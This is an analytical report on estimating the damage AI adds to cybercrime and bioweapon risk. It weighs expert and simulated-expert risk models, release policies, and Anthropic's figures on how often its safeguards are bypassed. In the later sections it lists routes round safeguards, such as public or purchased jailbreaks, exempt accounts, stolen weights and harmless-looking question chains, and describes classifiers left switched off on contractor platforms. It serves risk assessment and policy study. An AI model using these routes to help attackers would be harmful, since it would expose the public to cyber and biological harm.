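In two of the nine models, expected damage is lower with the AI of late 2025 than without it. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrow ranges and partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The most capable states are unlikely to keep using tools that make them worse at espionage, so these two results probably reflect faults in the method rather than real effects of AI.

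The paper compares the scenarios as multiples of the baseline but advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, so the table gives only the direction of each change.

| Scenario | Attackers | Damage with late-2025 AI | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing to redirect payments | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Higher | Largest increase of the nine |
| Data theft and extortion | One to three people with about $10,000 | Higher | More attacks, but no better chance of success |
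| Stealing and selling log-ins | One to three people with about $10,000 | Higher | At least one factor falls |
| Overloading online services | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Higher | At least one factor falls |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | About ten people with about $1 million | Higher | Human experts expect a much larger rise |
| Ransomware, large firms | About ten people with about $1 million | Lower | Simulated experts expect AI to hinder extortion |
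| Sabotage of a regional power company | A leading state-level institution | Higher | Successful attacks rise more than for the large company |
| Sabotage of a large power company | A leading state-level institution | Higher | Little help yet with sophisticated exploits |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | A top unit of a leading state | Lower | All four factors fall |

When AI can solve the hardest tasks in the study, total damage is higher than with the AI of late 2025.

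The largest increase, in phishing, has the weakest link to the benchmarks. The simulated experts attributed it to AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients, which neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures. The estimate therefore reflects the language model's existing information about phishing much more than the test scores, though it may well be right.

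SaferAI also calculated how much each factor contributes to the change by comparing the logarithms of the factors' increases. In the invented ransomware example, the higher success rate accounts for about 45% of the rise, and the larger numbers of groups and attempts account for the rest. No factor dominates across the nine real models, and the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor.

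Adding up the nine results would not give the total cost of AI-enabled cybercrime. The scenarios are narrow, so they miss many attacks, and they also overlap. The model of stolen log-ins, for example, includes the damage from ransomware attacks that use them.

### Where a safeguard would enter

None of the nine results accounts for developers' safeguards. In the risk models, attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed the safeguards or because they use a modified open-weight model. Murray and colleagues justify this by pointing out that even leading systems remained vulnerable to jailbreaks, so determined attackers could reach most capabilities. The models therefore estimate the risk that AI adds, but not the risk that remains after safeguards.

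They suggest that a later version could include a further factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This factor should apply only to the damage that AI adds:

damage with safeguards = baseline damage + chance of access × (damage with full access − baseline damage)

In the invented ransomware example, expected damage is $251 million without AI, and access to AI adds $535 million. With a 40% chance of access, expected damage is 251 + 0.4 × 535 = $465 million. Multiplying the whole $786 million by 40% would give $314 million, which is too low because it also discounts the damage criminals would cause without AI. With perfect safeguards, that method would give zero instead of $251 million.

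The network could represent this without any new parts, because users can already enter a mixture of AI capabilities rather than a single score. They could put 60% on the baseline and 40% on the AI of late 2025, but they would have to link the two benchmarks. Otherwise some simulated attackers would have AI for the steps tied to BountyBench but not for those tied to Cybench.

Choosing the chance of access would be harder because, as in biology, the attackers who get past safeguards are probably not typical. During the experts' discussion, someone pointed out that eight sellers account for 80% of the offers of access to hacked networks, and that ransomware groups are probably similarly concentrated. If the 40% of groups that obtain AI are responsible for 80% of the added damage, the total is $679 million instead of $465 million. The chance of access would also differ between scenarios, because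 a state's intelligence service will find a jailbreak more easily than an amateur with $1,000. It would also depend on how the developer releases the model, for which Halstead and Righetti and Anterola and colleagues have made explicit estimates.

### When AI has solved the benchmarks

SaferAI required benchmarks that existing AI had not solved, so that its risk models could cover future systems. The highest level it asked about was an AI that could solve the hardest BountyBench task and the Cybench task ranked 38th of 42. AI has since passed the levels in the study, which changes what the risk models can be used for.

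The mapping is flat above the highest level, so a system that only just solves the hardest tasks gets the same damage estimate as one that could break into almost anything. The models can then no longer rank new systems by risk, and their top estimate is at best a lower bound for the strongest ones. That estimate is also the least reliable, because it concerned an AI that none of the experts had seen and the human answers varied most at this level.

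Adding a harder benchmark means repeating the elicitation, because the old answers don't show what a score on the new test implies. With human experts this takes weeks or months per scenario, and new AI models may arrive faster than that. Simulated experts could respond quickly enough, but their estimates differed most from the human ones at high levels of capability. Evidence that doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, such as records of real attacks or trials in realistic networks, would probably be a better long-term basis for estimates than another benchmark.

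Now that AI has passed the top level, the estimates for that level can be tested, because they are predictions about the present rather than about a hypothetical AI. In their companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues write that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses stay about the same, reviewers can look for the mistake. Such a check would be informative but not decisive. Losses could stay flat because the experts overestimated AI, because safeguards kept it from criminals, or because firms improved their defences, and the risk models don't include the last two.

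### Fifty narrow questions or one broad one

Critics of this approach question the need for experts to estimate dozens of small probabilities. Someone who understands ransomware could estimate the annual damage directly from everything known about a new AI system, including what happened when people used it. That person would also allow for effects the risk model leaves out. More criminals take up an attack when it becomes more profitable. Firms spend more on security as losses grow, and governments may intervene. Attackers use up the easiest targets, and defenders can use the same AI to find and fix their own flaws.

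These effects can be as large as those the model includes. In the invented example, damage with AI is $786 million. If firms respond by patching faster, so that the chance of breaking in falls from 75% back to 60%, damage drops to $629 million. If the profits attract twice as many groups, damage rises to almost $1.6 billion. Murray and colleagues hold defences constant because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. That may be true for a year or two, but it is a poor assumption for AI far more capable than today's.

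SaferAI's modellers reply that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to think about. Two experts given a broad question may imagine different attacks, and so appear to disagree about the risk when they are answering different questions. A security team also can't tell from a single total which part of an attack AI helps with most. The modellers accept that treating attackers and defenders as fixed is a serious weakness, and that multiplying the estimates together may undo what they gain by asking narrower questions. They could add statistical links between factors, such as profit and the number of attacks, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of those links too. They doubt that experts asked for a total would handle such effects any better.

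The critics reply that if experts agree on all the parts and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine, which the modellers have decided for them.

The comparison between human and simulated experts gives each side some support. The two groups agreed about the chance of each step but not about the damage, so consensus on narrow questions is not a sign that the total is right. But breaking the estimate into parts showed that the gap came mainly from the numbers of attackers and attempts and the size of the losses. Two direct estimates of the total that differed by a factor of ten would not have shown why. It makes sense to ask both kinds of question and investigate when the answers conflict, which SaferAI hopes to do. It says it hasn't yet because of limited time and money, though one more question seems a small addition to a survey that already had 50.

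### A proposal for thresholds from Berkeley

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity propose using Bayesian networks to help define the point at which cyber risk from AI becomes intolerable. They criticise developers' thresholds for using vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and for treating a system as safe until it crosses a line. Some developers also measure new models only against earlier ones, so small increases could add up to a large risk without any single model seeming to add much.

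Their example is a phishing network that includes defences from the start. Whether an employee opens a malicious email depends on how well the AI writes and on the firm's email filters. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in fully automated AI messages, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI filter caught 97.25% of phishing messages without flagging any legitimate ones. If these rates applied to 1,000 messages, the AI would get about 540 clicks with no filter and about 15 with one, while ordinary phishing with no filter would get 120. Few firms filter every message this well, and attackers would adjust their messages to get through. Still, a model of the attacker alone would miss a difference of this size.

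The proposal also lists refusal rates, which reflect developers' safeguards, among the evidence a network could use. The network would update as new evidence arrived, so an unexpected wave of attacks could change its estimates of AI's contribution. SaferAI's simpler networks can't update in this way. But this flexibility requires additional arrows, each with its own probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be enough data to supply them.

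So far the Berkeley network is only an illustration. It has no estimate of annual damage to compare with SaferAI's, and Jackson and colleagues write that there is no standard method yet for turning test results into probabilities. They also don't propose a number for the threshold, because they think society has to decide how much risk people should have to accept and that better statistics can't answer that question.

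## Estimating cyber damage under different release policies

SaferAI's nine cyber models assume that attackers can use AI without restriction, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of a developer restricting it. Researchers tried to estimate that effect in two later studies. Halstead and Righetti asked specialists and superforecasters how three release policies would change the risk from computer worms, while Anterola and colleagues multiplied their damage estimates by a factor for each way of releasing a model. In both studies, estimated damage is lower under closed release than under open release, but the size of the difference is unclear, partly because safeguards against hacking also hinder the people who fix software.

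### The capability behind the worm study

Halstead and Righetti study worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt the data on large numbers of computers. They argue that the hardest part of making one is getting what they call an elite exploit. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to take control of a computer. An elite exploit works remotely, gives the attacker at least an administrator's powers, needs no click from the victim, and works on more than 10 million systems. They estimate its market price at around $10 million.

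Their scenario supposes that a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Respondents to their survey estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, so 2,500 to 25,000 people would gain an ability that mainly states have now. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two worms of this kind since 2009, came from North Korea and Russia respectively.

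Past worms offer some evidence about whether individuals would use this capability. Between 1998 and 2005, individuals regularly launched worms, some of which infected millions of computers, and several seem to have done it to show off. Better email filters and automatic updates then made worms much harder to write, and lone hackers stopped launching major ones. Halstead and Righetti infer that these hackers still wanted to launch worms but no longer could. That is plausible, but only four of the 17 major worms in their data damaged files, and two of those were WannaCry and NotPetya. People who would clog networks for fun may not be willing to do more serious harm, such as destroying a hospital's records.

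Halstead and Righetti estimate that the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and they think both could have been far worse. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers meant to limit the damage to Ukraine. Worst-case versions might have cost around $100 billion. They use $150 billion as a rough upper bound for a worm today, based on scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's.

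### A risk model and direct questions

Their risk model covers five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the leading states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members can launch a worm by the chance that at least one of them would want to that year. The result is p, the chance of an attack from that class, and the classes combine as follows:

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

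Suppose that p, the annual chance of an attack by each group, is 1% for lone hackers, 1% for criminal groups, 4% for middle-ranking states, 4% for the leading states and zero for hobbyists. The chance of at least one attack is then 9.7%. If a worm does $20 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1.9 billion a year. If AI raises p for lone hackers to 20%, the chance of an attack rises to 27% and the expected damage to $5.4 billion, so AI adds $3.5 billion a year. All these inputs are invented. The calculation counts only the first major worm because that worm would change the odds of another, either by frightening companies into improving their security or by inspiring imitators.

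With the real inputs, AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in cyber damage. The 90% intervals span a factor of 10 to 100. Respondents also disagreed about who would be responsible for the damage, especially about how willing states are to release worms and how capable the middle categories of attacker are.

The AI figure may be too low because the model treats everyone in a class as equally capable, while in the scenario a quarter of a class gains an ability that the rest lack. If ten lone hackers want to release a worm and each has a 25% chance of being able to, the chance that at least one of them can is 94%. But a respondent who entered 25% for the class's capability and near certainty for its willingness would get only about 25%. Halstead and Righetti write in a footnote that a separate input for the number of attackers might have been better.

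The direct questions avoid this problem because respondents gave an overall probability. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered the survey, two of the experts in a shorter version. Around the turn of the year, 13 superforecasters and four experts answered questions about the model's inputs again, this time for a period of twelve months instead of three. The researchers chose experts they could easily reach, and there were so few that each expert median depends on one or two people.

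All respondents read a 16-page summary of the evidence that left out the researchers' own estimates. In Righetti's biology study, the reviewers had read his numbers first, so agreement between respondents and researchers means more here, although some of the worm experts had also commented on drafts.

The direct results come from the first wave. The baseline probabilities in the table come from dividing the published figures by the published ratios.

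| | No further AI progress | With the capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, median expert | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
| The same, median superforecaster | about 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Expected damage from all such worms in 2026, median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
| The same, median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

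The baseline probabilities are reasonable given the past. NotPetya is the only worm since 2009 to have caused $10 billion in damage, which suggests an annual probability of about 6%. The superforecasters' estimate was close to that and the experts' was twice as high, but one event is too little evidence to tell which group was right.

Halstead and Righetti convert these probabilities into expected damage by assuming that a worm would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. The median expert's forecast then implies baseline damage of $2.4 billion a year, and the median superforecaster's implies $990 million. Applying the ratios in the table, they would expect AI to add about $6 billion a year using the expert forecast or $2 billion using the superforecaster one. Both figures fit the risk model's range.

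### Why the researchers distrust the baseline damage

The respondents' baselines for total damage, $15 billion and $10 billion, are about ten times the historical average, which Halstead and Righetti put at around $1 billion a year. Smaller worms can't plausibly explain the gap, because most of the damage from worms comes from the few largest. The researchers therefore call these baselines implausible and give more weight to their other methods.

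The way the researchers calculated expected damage probably explains much of the excess. Respondents gave a probability for each of several ranges of damage, and the researchers multiplied each probability by the damage in that range and added the results. The median superforecaster gave a 35% chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion, and a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. At the midpoint of each range, the first adds about $0.2 billion to expected damage and the second adds $5.5 billion. So more than half of the $10 billion baseline may come from an event at least six times as bad as the researchers' upper bound.

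Nobody can refute a probability as low as 0.1% from the historical record, so the case against it depends on the analysis of how much damage a worm could do. But people who have to put a number on an almost unimaginable outcome may well write 0.1% when they mean "practically never", and here that choice changes the estimate by billions of dollars. Respondents could correct the calculated total if it didn't match their views, and the table shows the baselines they confirmed, though few people can judge intuitively whether $10 billion a year is too high.

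The ratios are more trustworthy than the dollar amounts, because anything that inflated the baseline probably inflated the AI scenario too. On every measure, the capability makes the risk roughly three to five times as large. Subtracting the baselines gives increases of $52 billion for the experts and $23 billion for the superforecasters, but these differences include the same inflated tail. Halstead and Righetti conclude only that AI would plausibly add billions of dollars a year in damage, a claim the evidence supports much better.

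### Three release policies

The estimates so far assume that the developer publishes the model's weights without any safeguards. In the first wave, respondents also considered two alternatives.

Under the first alternative, the model stays on the company's servers, refuses requests to find flaws or write exploits, and has protection against jailbreaks. The survey specified that five testers working for a week can't find a universal jailbreak, one that works for most forbidden requests, but ten testers working for two months can. Companies aim to fix each new one within two weeks. Respondents therefore had to imagine safeguards that would stop most people but not a patient group. Even after a jailbreak is found, the two weeks before it is fixed may be too short for a lone hacker who needs three months with the model.

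The other alternative gives defenders a head start. The public gets the protected model, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations of vetted security testers get a model without refusals. The developer publishes the weights after four months.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought each policy would reduce the chance of a $10 billion worm compared with immediate open release. Respondents disagreed widely about the size of the reduction, and some expected it to be small. They generally thought refusals would hinder hobbyists and lone hackers the most. Many worried that a skilled group would steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits to others. Some doubted that four months was long enough for defenders to check so much software, or thought the later open release would cancel most of the benefit.

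The survey reports the risk under each policy as a share of the risk under open release, which readers could easily mistake for the share of AI-added risk that remains. Suppose an expert thinks a policy leaves 70% of the total risk. The chance of a worm then falls from 41% to about 29%, which removes 12 of the 29 percentage points that AI added, or 42% of them. A policy that cancelled AI's whole contribution would still leave a 12% chance, which is 29% of the total. Early access for defenders could in principle reduce the risk further, since they might also repair flaws that attackers would have found without AI.

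For the closed-model policy, respondents also had to assume that no open-weight model was meaningfully better than the best ones of August 2024. This was no longer true by mid-2026. The trade publication CyberScoop reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs very strongly at many hacking tasks. The survey's answers about closed models therefore describe what safeguards would achieve if every leading developer used them, which no single company can ensure.

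### What safeguards cost defenders

Defenders and attackers both have to find a software flaw before they can fix or exploit it, so a model that refuses to look for flaws hinders both. Refusals in biology also hinder legitimate researchers, but those researchers are rarely about to remove the weakness that an attacker would use.

Safeguards can leave cyber risk higher than open release would if they also stop defenders from using the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unrestricted AI triples the risk from attackers but lets defenders repair flaws that account for 60% of it. Open release then leaves the risk at 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 times its original level. Safeguards that limit the attackers' gain to a doubling but block defenders entirely leave it at twice the original level. If the same safeguards apply to the public but defenders have full access, the risk is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times the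 original level.

This assumes that the repairs have reached users. On the day of release none have, so open release triples the risk and release with safeguards doubles it. Halstead and Righetti think AI would help attackers at first mainly because users are slow to install updates. AI can speed up finding flaws and writing exploits and repairs, but it does less to get people to install an update. In data from 2008 to 2014, it took about 100 days for half of users to install one. For widely used software today, the researchers think 90% might do so within two weeks to three months, though they have found little recent data.

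If so, installation would take two weeks to three months of the defenders' four-month head start, leaving one to three and a half months to find the flaws and write the repairs. Even then, if 10% of a program's 100 million installations haven't been updated, 10 million computers remain exposed, about the number that Halstead and Righetti require for an elite exploit.

Over a longer period, the balance may shift towards defenders, who can check new software with AI before they release it. Halstead and Righetti suggest that this could start to help after six to twelve months, as new versions replace old ones. They don't claim to know the net effect, which also depends on who the attackers are. AI that makes exploits easier to write doesn't make a state more dangerous if it could already write elite ones and doesn't want to release a worm, but the repairs still protect everyone.

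### How Mythos overtook the forecasts

The survey also asked when AI would reach the assumed capability. The study's summary gives median answers of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, but a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. In April 2026, before Halstead and Righetti published, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at writing exploits.

Earlier models had been good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts when Anthropic asked it to exploit a set of flaws in Firefox. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. It also found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Halstead and Righetti write that both forecasts "now appear conservative" and that an open, unprotected model of this class might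 well meet their condition.

Nobody has run the study that the scenario describes. Anthropic's results came from expert teams with large computing budgets, not from lone hackers, and none of the exploits it described had all four features of an elite exploit. The closest one worked remotely, needed no click and gave full control, but it targeted an operating system that few servers use. Still, the forecasters had expected the scenario to be at least three years away, and within a year of the survey the remaining doubt was about how much such a model could help an ordinary hacker. The 2025 biology panel also expected AI to match a team of virologists later than it did.

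As in that case, the mistake has little direct effect on the conditional estimates, but the estimate that assumes hackers have the capability should now get more weight. The median expert's conditional estimates imply about a 15% chance per year of a $10 billion worm if there is a 10% chance that hackers would have the capability, and about 26% if that chance is 50%.

Anthropic's release of Mythos also partly tested the survey's policies. Anthropic first gave the model to about 150 vetted organisations, many more than the seven in the early-access scenario, and later released Fable, a version with strong cyber safeguards, to the public. It didn't publish the weights after four months. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about six months, so other developers may publish the weights of a similar model.

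A year without a huge worm would be weak evidence about either the forecasts or the policies. The experts put the chance of no such worm in 2026 at 88% in their baseline, and at 59% even if the capability were freely available.

### A factor for each kind of release

In a July 2026 paper that builds on SaferAI's method, Anterola and colleagues include the release policy in the calculation. For each type of attack, they multiply the harm from the attempts that AI adds by a release factor. They set this factor to 1 for public access through the developer's servers, so a factor of 2 means that a release allows twice as much AI-enabled harm as that kind of access.

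Their figures for ransomware attacks on large companies show how this works. Without AI, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year, half succeed, and each success costs $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. AI at the level of Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts, of which 60% succeed:

50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

The next table applies the release factors to this example. The last column gives the paper's totals for ten types of attack, which have their own factors.

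| Release | Factor | Added by ransomware on large companies | Added by all ten types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.009 | $108 million | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

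These figures are harm added to a baseline of $500 billion of cybercrime a year without AI. The estimated total harm remaining with safety filters is therefore about $539 billion, including the $39 billion added by AI. Even moving from public access to vetted customers would reduce the total by only about 12%.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the release factors are their own assumptions, with no measurements or citations behind them. They say each factor should account for the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability and speed those attackers keep, how often they escape detection, and possible leaks. For vetted access, they assume that 1% of low-skilled criminals would pass the checks, while nearly all leading states would pass by posing as legitimate customers. A company could measure some of this, for instance by testing how often its identity checks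 accept false applicants. Without such measurements, the table shows only what the assumed factors imply and is not evidence that vetting removes more than 99% of the added harm.

The 60% success rate has more evidence behind it, but not much. It comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed 2 of 10, and no model from before 2026 completed the attack. With only ten attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 88%, which would put the $12 billion estimate anywhere between $5 billion and $18 billion. The result also may not carry over to real company networks. When Anterola and colleagues multiply the success probabilities of the separate steps, taken mostly from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, they get 8.4%, and they don't resolve the discrepancy. SaferAI's figures describe criminals without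 AI, so the 8.4% conflicts more directly with the paper's own assumption that half of such attacks succeed without AI.

The calculation may also leave out a large part of AI's effect. It applies the higher success rate only to the attempts that AI adds, as if existing criminals wouldn't use AI. If they did, all 55,000 attempts would have a 60% success rate, and damage would rise from $100 billion to $132 billion. AI would then add $32 billion instead of $12 billion. Making the same change for every type of attack where the paper assumes a higher success rate raises the total for public access from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion.

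However, the model leaves out the benefits of AI to defenders. This matters most for phishing, common malware and similar crimes, which defenders already use AI to block and which account for 73% of the $67.9 billion. If defensive AI prevented half of that damage, the total would be $43.1 billion. The omission also biases the comparison between policies, because the paper assumes that publishing an AI model's weights always doubles the harm, however many flaws the public uses the model to repair. That assumes an answer to the question that divided Halstead and Righetti's respondents.

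The factors for safety filters are also doubtful because criminals can switch to a different model. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires a leading model, and that users can easily remove the guardrails from open ones. If that is right, filters on the best models do little to reduce the common crimes that make up most of the paper's total. They would matter more for attacks that only the best models can help with, such as a worm that uses an elite exploit.

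Anterola and colleagues also calculate how strong safeguards would have to be to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. A developer would have to reduce exposure to 1/67.9, or about 1.5%, of its level under public access. The $1 billion threshold comes from a Californian law on advanced AI, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year's worth of small crimes, so it is only a reference point. They treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to test. Their firmest claim is that public access to a model like Mythos Preview adds more than $1 billion in harm a year, which holds even if the baseline is $100 billion instead of $500 billion. But most of the estimated harm comes from the assumed growth in common crime. Even if the model never succeeded in the simulated attack, it would still add $49.9 billion.

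### No figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological attacks but decline to put numbers into it, mainly because there are no past attacks to check an estimate against. An estimate for cybercrime may be badly wrong, but researchers can correct it as reports of real attacks come in.

AI's effect is also hard to estimate. Some stages of an attack depend mostly on information and others on physical work and practised skill, and AI tests measure the informational stages much better. Suppose that a three-stage attack has a 20% chance of success at an informational stage and 5% at each of two physical stages, so the whole attack has a 0.05% chance. Perfect information would raise this only to 0.25%. If AI also doubled the chance at both physical stages, the total would be 1%. Estimating the total therefore requires an estimate of AI's help at each stage. Anterola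 and colleagues found no published set of such estimates that covered the whole chain and was accepted by several companies. They also found no suitable test, because existing ones are too easy for current models, cover only part of the chain, or belong to a single company.

They also reject the conclusion that the physical stages will keep the risk low. Attackers may have more than one way through a stage, which a simple product that assumes one route per stage ignores, and laboratory automation may let AI do some of the physical work.

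Righetti faced the same lack of data but published a figure, with wide intervals and his reasoning for each input. Anterola and colleagues could have done the same, since their release factors for cyber are no better supported than many of his inputs. But they wanted a threshold that outsiders could check and regulators might one day enforce, which requires stronger evidence than a rough estimate meant to guide discussion. They describe a possible threshold, which would be met if AI, for example, doubled the chance of a successful attack in at least a tenth of simulations, with the improvement concentrated in the physical stages. The estimates for those stages would have to come from experts. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI, with SaferAI in charge of the risk modelling, is working on how to obtain them.

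## Reading developers' statements about their own safeguards

AI developers tend to describe the AI-added risk that remains after safeguards in words. Their documents contain many numbers, but most of these are test results. The documents should be the best evidence of the remaining risk, because developers know more than anyone else about how often people get past their safeguards.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rates the contribution of the company's models to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", but gives no probability. It also gives no numerical threshold for "catastrophic". Anthropic uses the word in its plain meaning and addresses legal definitions, such as the one in California's law on advanced AI, in separate documents.

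### An uplift of 2.53 and a threshold of 2.8

The rating is based partly on a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, participants with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic divides the Claude groups' scores by the internet group's to get an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Its threshold for the stricter protections it calls ASL-3 is 2.8.

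Anthropic's chapter on these weapons lists the 2.8-fold threshold without deriving it, so a reader can't tell what level of risk it represents. With an internet score of 25%, the score with AI must be 70% to reach the threshold. The result also depends heavily on the internet group's score. If that group had averaged 22%, Opus 4's 63% would have crossed the threshold. If it had averaged 36%, no model could have crossed it, because even perfect plans would have scored just under 2.8 times as high.

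The gap between 2.53 and 2.8 is also smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. Anthropic reports the Opus 4 score as 63% plus or minus 13 points, so the uplift could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, even if the internet group's 25% is exact.

The 2.53 figure is a ratio of grades, so it doesn't mean that an attacker with Opus 4 is 2.53 times as likely to succeed. All the participants made critical mistakes, and the chance of success may have been close to zero with or without the model.

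The threshold didn't settle whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. Anthropic writes in the two models' May 2025 system card that it had not established the need but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. It has since required them for every model at least as capable, and it saves the expensive trial for weaker models whose status is in doubt. The February report covers Claude Opus 4.6, but its uplift figure of 2.53 is for Opus 4, and the newer model's uplift is probably higher.

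The trial measured models without safeguards. The system card also reports a test with safeguards on. Opus 4 gave harmless answers to 98.43% of clearly forbidden requests across all subjects, and to 98.76% with the ASL-3 safeguards added. The added safeguards blocked every harmful answer about biology. These results are reassuring about people who ask openly, but the test doesn't measure what happens when someone deliberately tries to get past the safeguards.

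### Jailbreaks on one day in five to ten

Anthropic's estimate of how often jailbreaks are available comes closer to measuring remaining risk. According to Anthropic, many widely known universal jailbreaks get around the trained refusals of most current models, so an attacker facing refusals alone could probably get help at any time. Classifiers are meant to prevent this. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 classifiers in 2025, it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than 10–20% of days. "Highly effective" means the answers are about as good as the model's normal ones, and "publicly known" means a simple internet search would find the jailbreak.

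This 10–20% is a share of days, so multiplying it by an estimate of AI-added risk does not give the risk that remains after safeguards. That calculation requires the share of would-be attackers who get enough help. In Righetti's model, which Anthropic cites, AI without safeguards raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, an addition of 0.85 percentage points. Taking 10–20% of this would leave 0.09 to 0.17 points, and the total risk would be about 0.24% to 0.32% a year. This result resembles the 89% reduction implied by the 2025 expert panel only by coincidence.

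These two shares can be very different, because an attack takes months to prepare. Suppose a jailbreak works on a tenth of all days and a project lasts 90 days, starting at a random time. On average, the project then has nine days of access, but much depends on how those days are spread out:

| When the jailbreak works | Projects with any access | Projects with at least 20 days of access |
|---|---|---|
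| One day in every 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Two weeks in every 20 | 74% | 0% |
| One stretch of 36 days a year | 35% | 24% |

Frequent short openings are the most dangerous pattern if one day of access is enough, because they give every attacker what they need, but only the long stretch matters if an attacker needs weeks. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, though it admits that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next report, considers this more likely than Anthropic does. He argues that an attacker may be stuck on only a few problems, so a single conversation could help substantially. Patient attackers could also save up their questions until a jailbreak appears.

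Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, sometimes much worse according to Anthropic's limited testing. If an attacker gets only half the usual benefit, the calculated added risk also falls by half.

However, the estimate covers only public jailbreaks. Anthropic lists seven other ways to get help, one of them redacted. An attacker could find a jailbreak privately or buy one, misuse an account exempt from the classifiers, steal the model's weights or use a stolen copy, or ask a series of harmless-looking questions. The company considers these routes less likely. But if each of the seven independently worked for one attacker in fifty, about 13% of attackers would get help through at least one, as large a share as the calculation started with.

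Many exemptions already exist. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exempt users, a few hundred other users have exemptions, and Anthropic is willing to provide models without classifiers to US government users with security clearances. Most of these people have been vetted to some degree, so they are probably much less dangerous than the general public. Still, the risk of misuse through exemptions does not depend on how many days a public jailbreak works.

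### What happened after the forecast

As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak that had worked against the classifiers in more than six months. If public jailbreaks had worked on a random tenth of days, six months without one would be almost impossible. If they had instead worked during a single 36-day stretch each year, a six-month period would miss that stretch about 41% of the time. The record is therefore strong evidence against frequent, short periods of vulnerability but only weak evidence against rare, long ones, which matter more if an attack takes months of help.

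The record also includes only the jailbreaks that Anthropic noticed. The company pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 hackers a month take part. It also hires firms to search criminal forums, though it acknowledges that they may find nothing only because they didn't get into the right places. Reviewing logged conversations afterward could have shown how often real users find jailbreaks, but Anthropic has put less effort into this because it didn't find the results useful enough.

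Hackers and outside testers did find some jailbreaks privately, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped. The February report doesn't give the fix times, which would be useful because the number of days on which a jailbreak works depends on both how often people find one and how long it lasts. For example, a jailbreak would work on about 10% of days if people found three public ones a year that each lasted 12 days, or 36 that each lasted one day.

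The number of jailbreaks found also depends on who is looking. Mowshowitz reads the August 2026 Risk Report as showing that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new ones than Anthropic's other sources. An attacker is unlikely to be as skilled as a government institute, but the institute's success suggests that a bug bounty can turn up few jailbreaks even when many remain.

### Eleven months without classifiers

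The February report mentions only in a footnote that classifiers might stop working. Anthropic writes there that it would treat such a period as somewhat like one with a universal jailbreak, but worse, and that it expected these events to be rare. By then, the classifiers had been off for about nine months on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models.

The Next Web attributes this to a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging, so nothing from these conversations reached the company's usual reviews. About 50,000 people had access between May 2025 and April 2026, and most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, often with checks that Anthropic considers too weak to stop even a low-skilled attacker. The 133 million exchanges averaged about 2,700 per person, far more than the dozens of answers that Anthropic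 thinks a non-expert would need.

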